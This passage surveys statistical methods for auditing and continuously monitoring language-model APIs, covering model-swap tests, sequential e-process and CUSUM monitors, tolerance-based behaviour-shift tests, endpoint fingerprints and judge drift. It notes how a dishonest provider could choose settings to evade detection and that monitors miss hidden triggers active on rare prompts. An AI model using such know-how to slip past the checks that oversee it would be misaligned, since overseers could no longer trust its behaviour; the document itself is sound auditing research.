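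Zhang and colleagues came close to this result with real services. Their test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that all claimed to serve the same open-weight model. They attribute the differences to lower-precision weights and to the software, not to swapped models.

The alternative is to define "no change" as a set of acceptable distributions, a composite null. The test must then keep the false alarm rate within the limit for every distribution in the set, so the one most likely to trigger a false alarm determines the threshold. Gao and colleagues used a set of two when their audit accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. A larger set protects more honest providers from false alarms, but it also lets dishonest ones change more without being detected.

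### Ranking each response against a local copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses a single P. It is for open-weight models, which the tester can also run locally. The test sends each prompt to the API only once, so the prompts can be ordinary user questions, which a provider would find hard to recognise as a test and redirect to the right model.

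For each prompt, the tester generates 100 responses with the local copy, then scores these and the API's response. The score depends on how high each token in the response is in the local model's list of likely next tokens. The rank of the API's response is the fraction of local responses with lower scores, so it is 0.83 if 83 of them score lower. When the two models are the same, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The Cramér-von Mises test measures how far the observed ranks differ from this even spread, using the squared distance between the two cumulative distributions.

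Swapping the model on a share ρ of requests multiplies the distance by ρ. Zhu and colleagues show that the required sample is inversely proportional to the squared distance, so for this test too it is proportional to 1/ρ². Suppose the provider swaps the model on 10% of requests, and every swapped response scores higher than all 100 local responses to the same prompt. With 100 prompts, the test would detect the swap only about half the time. A test that counted the responses with the highest possible rank would detect it more than 99% of the time, because there would be about ten of them, compared with about one from an unchanged model.

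Zhu and colleagues report the area under the curve of power against the share of requests swapped. If power jumps from almost zero to almost one at some share, the area is roughly one minus that share. For hidden system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules, the area was between 0.86 and 0.90, so the test began to work reliably once about 10% to 14% of requests were swapped. For a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the area was 0.39, which corresponds to a share of about 60%. For the 8-bit version it was 0.05, and the test had almost no power even when the provider swapped every request.

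Zhu and colleagues also tested real providers against their own local copies of the models. Two providers of a small Llama model failed 96% and 99% of the time, but the test couldn't show whether they had swapped the model or just served it differently. The researchers also ran Gao and colleagues' test, which compares samples of whole completions. It flagged one provider of a Mistral model every time because that provider's responses lacked a leading space. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%. The same test flagged two of the three models about 14% of the time when the only known difference was the type of processor, although the intended false alarm rate was 5%.

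### Surprise after adjusting for temperature

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, builds the composite null into its test. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all of a provider's responses together, whereas a model swap adds individual responses that are unusual for the advertised model. The test relies on this difference.

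The tester first measures how surprising each response is. The surprisal of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that a local copy of the advertised model assigns to it. The test subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect at that point, adds up the differences over the response, and divides by their standard deviation:

z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal)

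For example, suppose that at each of 30 positions the original model produces a common word 90% of the time and a rarer one 10% of the time. A typical response contains three of the rarer words and has a z of zero. A response with eight or more has a z above 3, which happens in 0.8% of the original model's responses. If the substitute produces the rarer word 30% of the time, 72% of its responses have a z above 3. If the substitute answers 10% of 200 requests, it would produce about 14 responses with a z above 3, while an unchanged model would produce one or two across all 200.

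Before counting, the tester adjusts for temperature. If the provider uses a temperature of 1 instead of 0.5, nearly all its responses become more surprising, so many z values could exceed 3 without any swap. The tester tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the z values add up to nearly zero. This adjustment hides a small part of a real swap. In one setting, swapping the model on 10% of requests raised the estimated temperature from 0.50 to 0.57.

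The test then counts the responses with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model locally in 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and levels of precision. For each configuration, they found the count that honest batches exceeded no more than 5% of the time, and used the highest of these counts as the threshold. For 200 responses, the threshold was between 5 and 8.

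The threshold depends on which configurations the tester includes. When Mei and colleagues left out the five configurations that apply penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time on short responses. They had found in an earlier study that the developer applies such a penalty. A tester who didn't know this could easily have mistaken the penalty for a model swap.

### What 200 requests detected

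Mei and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, on 26 endpoints they classed as honest. They used short responses of up to 30 tokens with fixed sampling settings, and long responses of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. The highest false alarm rate on any endpoint was 6.9%, above the 5% used to set the threshold but within the 10% limit they had chosen for real providers.

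These 26 endpoints were the easier ones. Mei and colleagues analysed ten others separately because they used 4-bit weights, added a system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. One of the ten has a documented system prompt of its own, and the test flagged it 79% of the time on short responses and 99% on long ones. On long responses, the test also flagged five of the six Gemma endpoints in this group between 13% and 53% of the time. These are false alarms only if users would accept a model with 4-bit weights or an added system prompt as the one they paid for.

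To measure power, the researchers mixed real responses from substitutes with responses they generated locally from the advertised model. The first four rows of the table show the main substitute for each setting. For Qwen this was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, from an unnamed third party, and for Gemma it was a cheaper model from the same family.

| Advertised model and responses | Substitute | 5% swap, 200 requests | 10% swap, 200 requests | 25% swap, 200 requests | 10% swap, 400 requests |
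|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | previous release, third party | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen, long | previous release, third party | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma, short | cheaper sibling | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | cheaper sibling | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, long | previous release, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The median power to detect a 10% swap with 200 requests was 99% across all 16 combinations of substitute and setting. An audit of that size cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But the test works only for models with public weights, because the tester has to calculate the surprisal. The mixtures also assume that a dishonest provider otherwise uses the default settings. A provider whose usual settings produced fewer surprising responses would be harder to catch.

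In the last row, where the previous release came from its developer's own platform, the test never detected a 10% swap on long responses, with either 200 or 400 requests. On short responses with fixed settings, however, it detected this version 42% of the time, against 33% for the third party's. The difference on long responses therefore probably comes from the platform's default settings. If these make unlikely words rarer, the older model's responses contain few surprising words, and a test that counts only unusually surprising responses would miss them. A dishonest provider could choose such settings deliberately.

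### Two other tests under the same calibration

Mei and colleagues also set the thresholds of the rank test and of Gao and colleagues' test to cover the same set of acceptable configurations. With 200 requests and short responses, neither test detected a 10% swap to the main substitutes (reported power 0%).

Mei and colleagues changed both tests from their original versions. In Gao and colleagues' test, they replaced the usual permutation threshold with the worst case over the acceptable configurations, and they used two responses per prompt from each side instead of an average of ten. They also used a worst-case threshold for the rank test and made small changes to how it handled ties, but kept its one API response and 100 local responses per prompt. In a separate check on Qwen, they ran Gao and colleagues' test with ten responses per prompt, and it still had no power against swaps of up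 to 25%.

The result shows how much power these tests lose under a composite null, but it doesn't rank the three methods fairly. Both older tests react strongly to temperature, which Zhu and colleagues consider an advantage because a tester may want to detect a wrong setting. Once the acceptable set includes several temperatures, the threshold has to be high enough to cover them all. API-TAIL avoids this by estimating the temperature first. When Mei and colleagues removed that step from their own test, its power also fell to zero in three of the four settings. They didn't try adding a temperature adjustment to the two older tests.

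### Where more requests stop helping

A simple calculation shows why extra requests can't always make up for a wide definition of "no change". Suppose a swap on every request would move some average score by d standard deviations, and acceptable configurations can move it by up to w in the same direction. The threshold has to lie above w, so the part of the drift that counts as evidence is ρd − w. The required sample is

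n = (z_α + z_β)² / (ρd − w)²

if ρd is greater than w. The table uses a 10% swap with d = 1, so ρd is 0.10.

| Largest acceptable shift, w (standard deviations) | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 619 |
| 0.02 | 970 |
| 0.05 | 2,470 |
| 0.08 | 15,500 |
| 0.10 or more | no number is enough |

Sampling noise shrinks as the tester collects more responses, but w stays the same. Once the noise is small compared with w, collecting more responses only helps the tester measure more precisely a shift that an honest provider could also have produced.

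Tells have a similar limit. In the long Qwen responses, the threshold was 5 unusual responses out of 200. If unusual responses occur independently, this implies that the least favourable acceptable configuration produces them about 1% to 1.3% of the time. A larger sample helps only if the substitute adds more than that, so a substitute that answers 10% of requests must give unusual responses at least about a tenth of the time. For the developer's version of the older Qwen model, the 7% power at a 25% swap implies that at most about 6% of its responses were unusual. By this rough estimate, a provider could send it nearly a fifth of all requests and still produce no more unusual responses than an honest provider might. This would explain why doubling the sample to 400 requests made no difference, even at a 25% swap.

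With short responses and fixed settings, increasing the number of requests from 200 to 400 did raise the power to detect the same substitute at a 10% swap, from 42% to 71%. Changing the request can therefore help detect a swap when a larger sample alone can't, provided the API lets the tester control the settings and the provider applies them. The tester could also lower the threshold by removing configurations from the acceptable set, but that is safe only if honest providers don't use them. To check this, the tester needs to know the provider's actual penalties, system prompt and precision, which most providers don't document.

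## A model watched continuously

A monitor that samples a deployed model every day keeps collecting responses until it raises an alarm, so it has no fixed sample size. Its speed is measured by the number of responses it collects between a change and the alarm. If the model's refusal rate rises from 5% to 10% just as monitoring begins, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the alarm comes after about 157 responses on average. The delay is longer if the change comes later or the tester doesn't know which change to expect.

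In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes scoring each interaction with a deployed model, for example by whether the model refused, and running a test on the stream of scores.

### Why repeating a test fails

Repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm increasingly likely. If a tester collects a fresh batch every week and tests each at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 93% chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year. Adding each batch to a growing sample and testing the whole sample slows this increase, because successive results are then correlated. With normally distributed scores, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. It keeps rising towards 100%, because a random total eventually strays past any fixed number of standard errors.

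*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured false alarms on simulated streams of 1,200 scored items. After every new observation, a z-test at the 5% level compared a rolling window of recent scores with the baseline. Li calls this the industry's default practice but cites no evidence of how common it is. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of drift-free streams of assistant responses and 67% of drift-free streams of summaries. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 60 streams of each kind, but both are far above 5%.

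A tester who knows in advance how many checks they will run can divide the 5% among them, but monitoring without an end date needs a different kind of test.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, Abraham Wald published a test in which the tester decides after each observation whether to stop. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios Q(x)/P(x) of the responses so far, and reports drift if the product reaches (1 − β)/α or no drift if it falls to β/(1 − α). Otherwise, the tester collects another response.

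For 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the two limits are 16 and 0.21. In the refusal example, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 92 responses if the model has changed and 80 if it hasn't. The best fixed-size test needs 169 either way. The sequential test needs fewer on average because it stops early when the evidence is clear.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a formula of this type to estimate how much human text is needed to tell which of two models predicts it better. With both error rates at 5%, the number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the difference in the models' average loss per token, or about 265 tokens for a difference of 0.01 nats. This estimate is probably too low, because Wald's error rates hold when the data come from one of the two distributions being compared, and human text comes from neither model.

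Wald's test also ends once its result is no drift, but a monitor has to keep running because the model could change later. Removing the test's lower limit solves this, because the test then stops only to raise an alarm.

### Betting against "no change"

We can see why this works by treating the product as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and, before each response, bets that the model has changed. In the refusal example, each refusal doubles the money (0.10/0.05) and each ordinary answer multiplies it by 0.947 (0.90/0.95). If the model hasn't changed, these bets are fair, since the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1.

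The table follows a short run with an unusually large number of refusals.

| Response | Outcome | Multiplier | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refusal | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | answer | 0.947 | 1.89 |
| 3 | refusal | 2 | 3.79 |
| 4 | refusal | 2 | 7.58 |
| 5 | answer | 0.947 | 7.18 |
| 6 | refusal | 2 | 14.4 |
| 7 | refusal | 2 | 28.7 |

With a 5% limit on false alarms, the tester raises the alarm when the money reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which happens here at the seventh response. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Fair bets can't raise the average amount of money above 1, but if more than one gambler in 20 reached 20 and stopped there, the average would exceed 1.

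An e-process is a running measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, no matter when the tester chooses to stop. The tester can check it after every response without raising the false alarm rate above its limit. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that the likelihood ratio is one example. Many other e-processes give valid but slower tests.

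### The average delay

Suppose the model has already changed when monitoring starts. Each response then raises the logarithm of the money by ln(Q(x)/P(x)), which averages D(Q||P). An identity that Wald also proved says that the average logarithm at the moment of the alarm equals the average number of responses times D(Q||P). At that moment the logarithm is ln(1/α) plus a little more, because the last bet usually carries the money past the threshold. Ignoring the excess gives

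average delay ≈ ln(1/α) / D(Q||P)

For refusals, D(Q||P) is 0.0207, so the delay is about 145 responses at α = 0.05 and 223 at α = 0.01. The delay depends on D(Q||P), rather than the D(P||Q) in Stein's lemma, because the evidence builds up over responses from the changed model.

The excess over the threshold is called the overshoot. In this example the alarm always comes on a refusal, which adds 0.693 to the logarithm, so the overshoot can't be larger than that. It averages about 0.25, which adds roughly 12 responses and brings the average delay to about 157. Overshoot also lowers the true lifetime false alarm rate to about 4%. Lowering the threshold from 20 to about 16 would raise that rate to the intended 5% and bring the average delay back to about 146.

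The leading term is therefore almost exact here, whereas for a fixed sample size Stein's formula gave 96 responses when the right number was 169. A fixed-size test has to be large enough to allow for an unlucky sample. A sequential test runs longer when the sample is unlucky and stops sooner when it is lucky, and these differences largely cancel in the average length.

The delay varies widely around its average. In the refusal example, half of the alarms come within about 115 responses, but one in five takes more than about 230. Polson and colleagues prove that this spread grows with the square root of ln(1/α), more slowly than the delay itself, so it matters less when α is very small. A tester who must be 80% sure of detecting the change by a set date is better off with the fixed-size test, which needs 169 responses.

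### Changes that come late

The calculation assumes that the money is still at 1 when the model changes. But until the model changes, the logarithm of the money falls by an average of D(P||Q), or 0.0167, per response. After 10,000 such responses it is about −167, and it would then take about 8,200 responses from the changed model to raise it to the threshold.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. The tester adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. However late the change comes, the total is never more than h below the threshold, so the average delay is roughly h/D(Q||P) or less.

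These resets come at a price. Every reset gives an unchanged model another chance to cross the threshold, so over a long enough period CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm. Its guarantee is about how often this happens. If h = ln A, at least A responses pass on average before a false alarm, which gives a delay of

ln(A) / D(Q||P)

For one false alarm per 10,000 responses, that is about 446 responses.

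At 100 responses a day, a monitor limited to one false alarm per 10,000 responses raises a false alarm about every 100 days. With a lifetime limit of 5%, at least 95% of unchanged models never trigger an alarm. The per-response limit suits a monitor whose alarms lead to a small follow-up test, while the lifetime limit suits one whose alarms lead to a public accusation.

| Limit on false alarms | Delay from the formula | Delay from a closer calculation |
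|---|---|---|
| 5% over the lifetime, change at the start | 145 | 157 |
| 1% over the lifetime, change at the start | 223 | 235 |
| One per 10,000 responses, CUSUM | 446 | 205 |
| One per million responses, CUSUM | 669 | 425 |

The last two rows show that the leading term isn't always accurate in monitoring. For small drifts, the threshold ln A is much higher than it needs to be. In the refusal example, a threshold of ln(10,000) gives about one false alarm per 750,000 responses, and a threshold of about 4.9 is enough for one per 10,000. The guarantee counts every response as a separate chance for a false alarm, although a chance run that starts at one response usually includes its neighbours too. Setting the threshold by simulating an unchanged model can cut the delay by more than half.

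Detection takes longer under a lifetime limit on false alarms when the change may come late. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, start a new e-process at every response and give each one a share of the permitted false alarms. The shares cannot add up to more than the whole, so later e-processes get smaller shares and need stronger evidence. The extra evidence grows with ln T, where T is the number of responses before the change. If it is exactly ln T, a change after 10,000 responses adds 9.2 to the 3.0 that the 5% limit already requires, and the delay rises from 145 responses to about 590, still far less than 8,200.

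### When the tester doesn't know P or Q

All these delays assume the tester bets on the right Q. If the tester bets on a refusal rate of 10% but the changed model refuses only 8% of the time, the average delay at the 5% limit is about 525 responses, compared with 371 for a bet on 8%. If the new rate is below 7.24%, the bets lose money on average, and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

The tester can instead divide the initial money among all possible refusal rates. The part placed near the true rate grows and soon makes up most of the total. Saha and Ramdas use a version of this method from Thomas Cover's work on investment portfolios. When only one rate is unknown, dividing the money lowers the logarithm of the total after n responses by about ½ ln n, plus a small constant, compared with betting it all on the true rate. In the refusal example, this increases the delay from 145 responses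 to about 270, but the monitor can then detect any new rate, higher or lower. More complicated changes have more unknowns, each of which lowers the logarithm by a similar amount.

As with a fixed sample size, an error in P raises the false alarm rate. If the reference rate is 6% instead of the assumed 5%, the average multiplier is 1.01, and the lifetime false alarm rate of the bet on 10% rises from about 4% to about 18%. Dividing the money among all rates makes this worse, because the monitor will then eventually detect the difference between 5% and 6% and raise a false alarm.

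A tester with no record of P can estimate it from the stream, as Saha and Ramdas do, but only if the stream contains enough responses from before the change. If the model changed just after monitoring began, the tester can't tell it from one that never changed.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, train a classifier on outputs stored from the reference distribution and from one or more alternatives. The classifier labels each new output with the distribution it most resembles, and evidence of a change builds up when some other label comes up more often than the reference label. They prove an upper bound on the average number of outputs before an alarm and extend the method to detecting a change partway through a stream.

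Their condition is that the classifier must give outputs from each distribution the correct label more often than any other label. Small drifts in a single feature don't meet this condition. When refusals rise from 5% to 10%, 90% of the changed model's responses are still ordinary answers. A classifier that uses only whether the model refused therefore can't label most of the changed model's responses correctly without mislabelling most of the reference model's. The tester would have to classify batches of responses instead, and wait for a whole batch before each bet.

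Dependence between responses can also make a bet unfair. If the monitor counts every response twice, for example because a user resends each request and gets the same result, the average multiplier for each pair is 1.05 instead of 1. Xie warns that real conversations are full of such dependence, since users adapt to earlier answers. A change in what users ask can also look like a change in the model. Sending a fixed set of prompts in fresh conversations mostly removes both problems, but it only tests the model on those prompts.

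### A test with a tolerance

A monitor that can detect any difference will eventually react to harmless ones. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, deal with this by adding a tolerance, ε, to a betting test. The tester sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, and a scoring function gives each response a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, then tries to give higher values to the baseline's scores than to the current model's. If φ is the network's output, each prompt multiplies the money by

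(1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε

Without the division, the bets are fair when the two models' scores have the same distribution. The division subtracts ε from the logarithm of the money at every step, so the money can't grow on average unless the network finds a difference larger than ε. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference that any permitted network could find. Their test handles a composite null, because it keeps the lifetime false alarm rate within α for every pair of models whose distance is at most ε.

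The tolerance slows detection. If the logarithm would otherwise grow by 0.03 per prompt, an alarm at the 5% limit takes about 100 prompts. A tolerance of 0.0038 raises this to 114, and one of 0.02 raises it to 300. With a tolerance of 0.03 or more, the logarithm stops growing, so extra prompts no longer help.

In the toxicity study, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on unsafe responses and saved ten versions of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Versions that had changed more needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds. When the two sets of responses came from the same model, the test raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

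They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, which also made it more toxic. For a strict tolerance, they used 0.0038, the distance between the original model's outputs at two sampling settings. At this tolerance, the test flagged all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It flagged each version less often as the tolerance rose towards that version's distance from the original, as it should. The test flagged one version in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances that should have allowed it, which is above the 5% limit but could be chance.

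The translation study shows how much the result depends on the choice of tolerance. Richter and colleagues allowed any change no larger than the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the examples raised the average score for translation quality only from 0.168 to 0.177, and the tolerance was 0.0072. The test then detected a switch to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. For Llama 3 70B, the examples raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, and the tolerance was 0.0604. A switch to the larger Aya model raised the score by more than half, to 0.123, but the test did not detect it in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts, because the tolerance allowed a change of about that size.

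The distance is also hard to measure. For two of the fine-tuned versions, the estimates kept rising as the network saw more data, until the researchers ran out of prompts. A tolerance based on a few thousand prompts may therefore be lower than the true distance, and a monitor that runs for much longer could learn to detect differences that the tester intended to ignore. The test is not designed for hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour on only a few special prompts, which an ordinary sample would almost never include.

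Richter and colleagues also repeated a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test after every 25 prompts, for up to 4,000 prompts. Each model had only 24 runs. The test raised false alarms in two of them (8.3%) for two of the models and in none for the third, a much smaller effect than in Li's study. Both samples came from the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than those of independent samples and may have hidden most of the inflation in the false alarm rate.

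### Fingerprints of commercial endpoints

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system for watching commercial APIs. The system periodically sends 800 short requests from a fixed list of prompts and keeps the first token of each reply as a sample, called a fingerprint. It converts the tokens to vectors, measures the distance between the new fingerprint and a baseline, and obtains a p-value from a permutation test. It accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints and takes a new baseline after each alarm.

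Leshin and colleagues tested the system on their own server by changing the model family, the version, the serving software, the numerical precision of the weights or the temperature. Every change triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. The delay in detecting a large change therefore depends only on how often the tester takes a fingerprint, and combining evidence from successive fingerprints matters only for small changes.

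These experiments produced no false alarms, but they were short. Leshin and colleagues compare every fingerprint with the same baseline, so a baseline that happens to be unrepresentative affects all the later p-values. They don't specify how they combine the evidence from these comparisons, but multiplying it as if the comparisons were independent would overstate it.

On commercial services, the system found large differences between providers of the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. Alarms that frequent suggest that the endpoint varied constantly, perhaps because requests went to different hardware, rather than that the model was replaced every few hours. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that one alarm had followed a move to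 different hardware after a machine failed. That alarm correctly detected a change, though the weights may well have been the same.

### When the judge changes

Behaviour monitoring usually relies on a second model to score the responses. If this judge is updated over months of monitoring, the scores can fall even though the monitored model hasn't changed.

Li separates the two causes with anchor items, a fixed set of old responses that people have already scored. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one of them again. A change in the monitored model can't affect these responses or their human scores, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed. One e-process tracks this gap, and others track the scores of new responses.

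If only the new scores trigger an alarm, the monitor reports a change in the product. If the anchors trigger one too, earlier or within a waiting period called the guard window, it reports a change in the judge. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the new scores, which may trigger an alarm before the anchors do.

In the main set-up, the judge scored 30% of new responses, and a cheaper judge scored all of them. The main judge also scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth response. Li simulated switching the main judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after 300 of 1,200 responses. The new judge gave slightly higher scores, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On assistant responses, the monitor identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 responses, or about 100 anchor scores. On summaries, it did so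 in 50 of 60 runs and raised no alarm in the other ten.

The 60 runs simulate one version change, so they don't show that the method would recognise 60 different updates. In a separate comparison of detectors, the same anchor test detected the switch in 58 of 60 runs, apparently because the other two alarms came before the change. So two of the 60 correct verdicts were probably false alarms that happened to be right. The monitor never attributed the change to the product, but this is weak evidence for the method, because the new judge gave higher scores and the test on new responses checks only for falls in score.

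A harder case was a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on assistant responses. Li ran it 60 times with an unchanged product and 60 times with one that had also become worse. The monitor blamed the judge in 91 of the 120 runs with a guard window of 50 responses, and in 110 with a window of 300. On summaries, where the prompt lowered scores further, the wider window gave the intended verdict in all 120 runs. (The text of the preprint says 240, but its table adds up to 120.)

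In half of these runs, however, both the judge and the product have changed, and the intended verdict is that only the judge has, because its scores for new responses are no longer reliable. The tester then has to recalibrate the judge before finding out whether the product has become worse.

The main set-up costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every response, or 0.68 to 0.71 times as much with the widest guard window on assistant responses. The anchors account for about 0.20 of this. A cheaper version costs 0.21 but misses most falls in product quality. With only 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 responses, the monitor detected the version change 7% of the time. These costs cover only the judge calls, so human scoring of the anchors is extra.

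Anchors can also become outdated. If people's idea of a good answer changes, the old human scores no longer represent it, and a judge that follows the new standard will appear to have drifted. A change that affects the judge on only one topic is harder to detect, because Li's test pools the anchors from all topics. Testing each topic separately would divide the same anchors among several tests, each with fewer scores and a stricter threshold.
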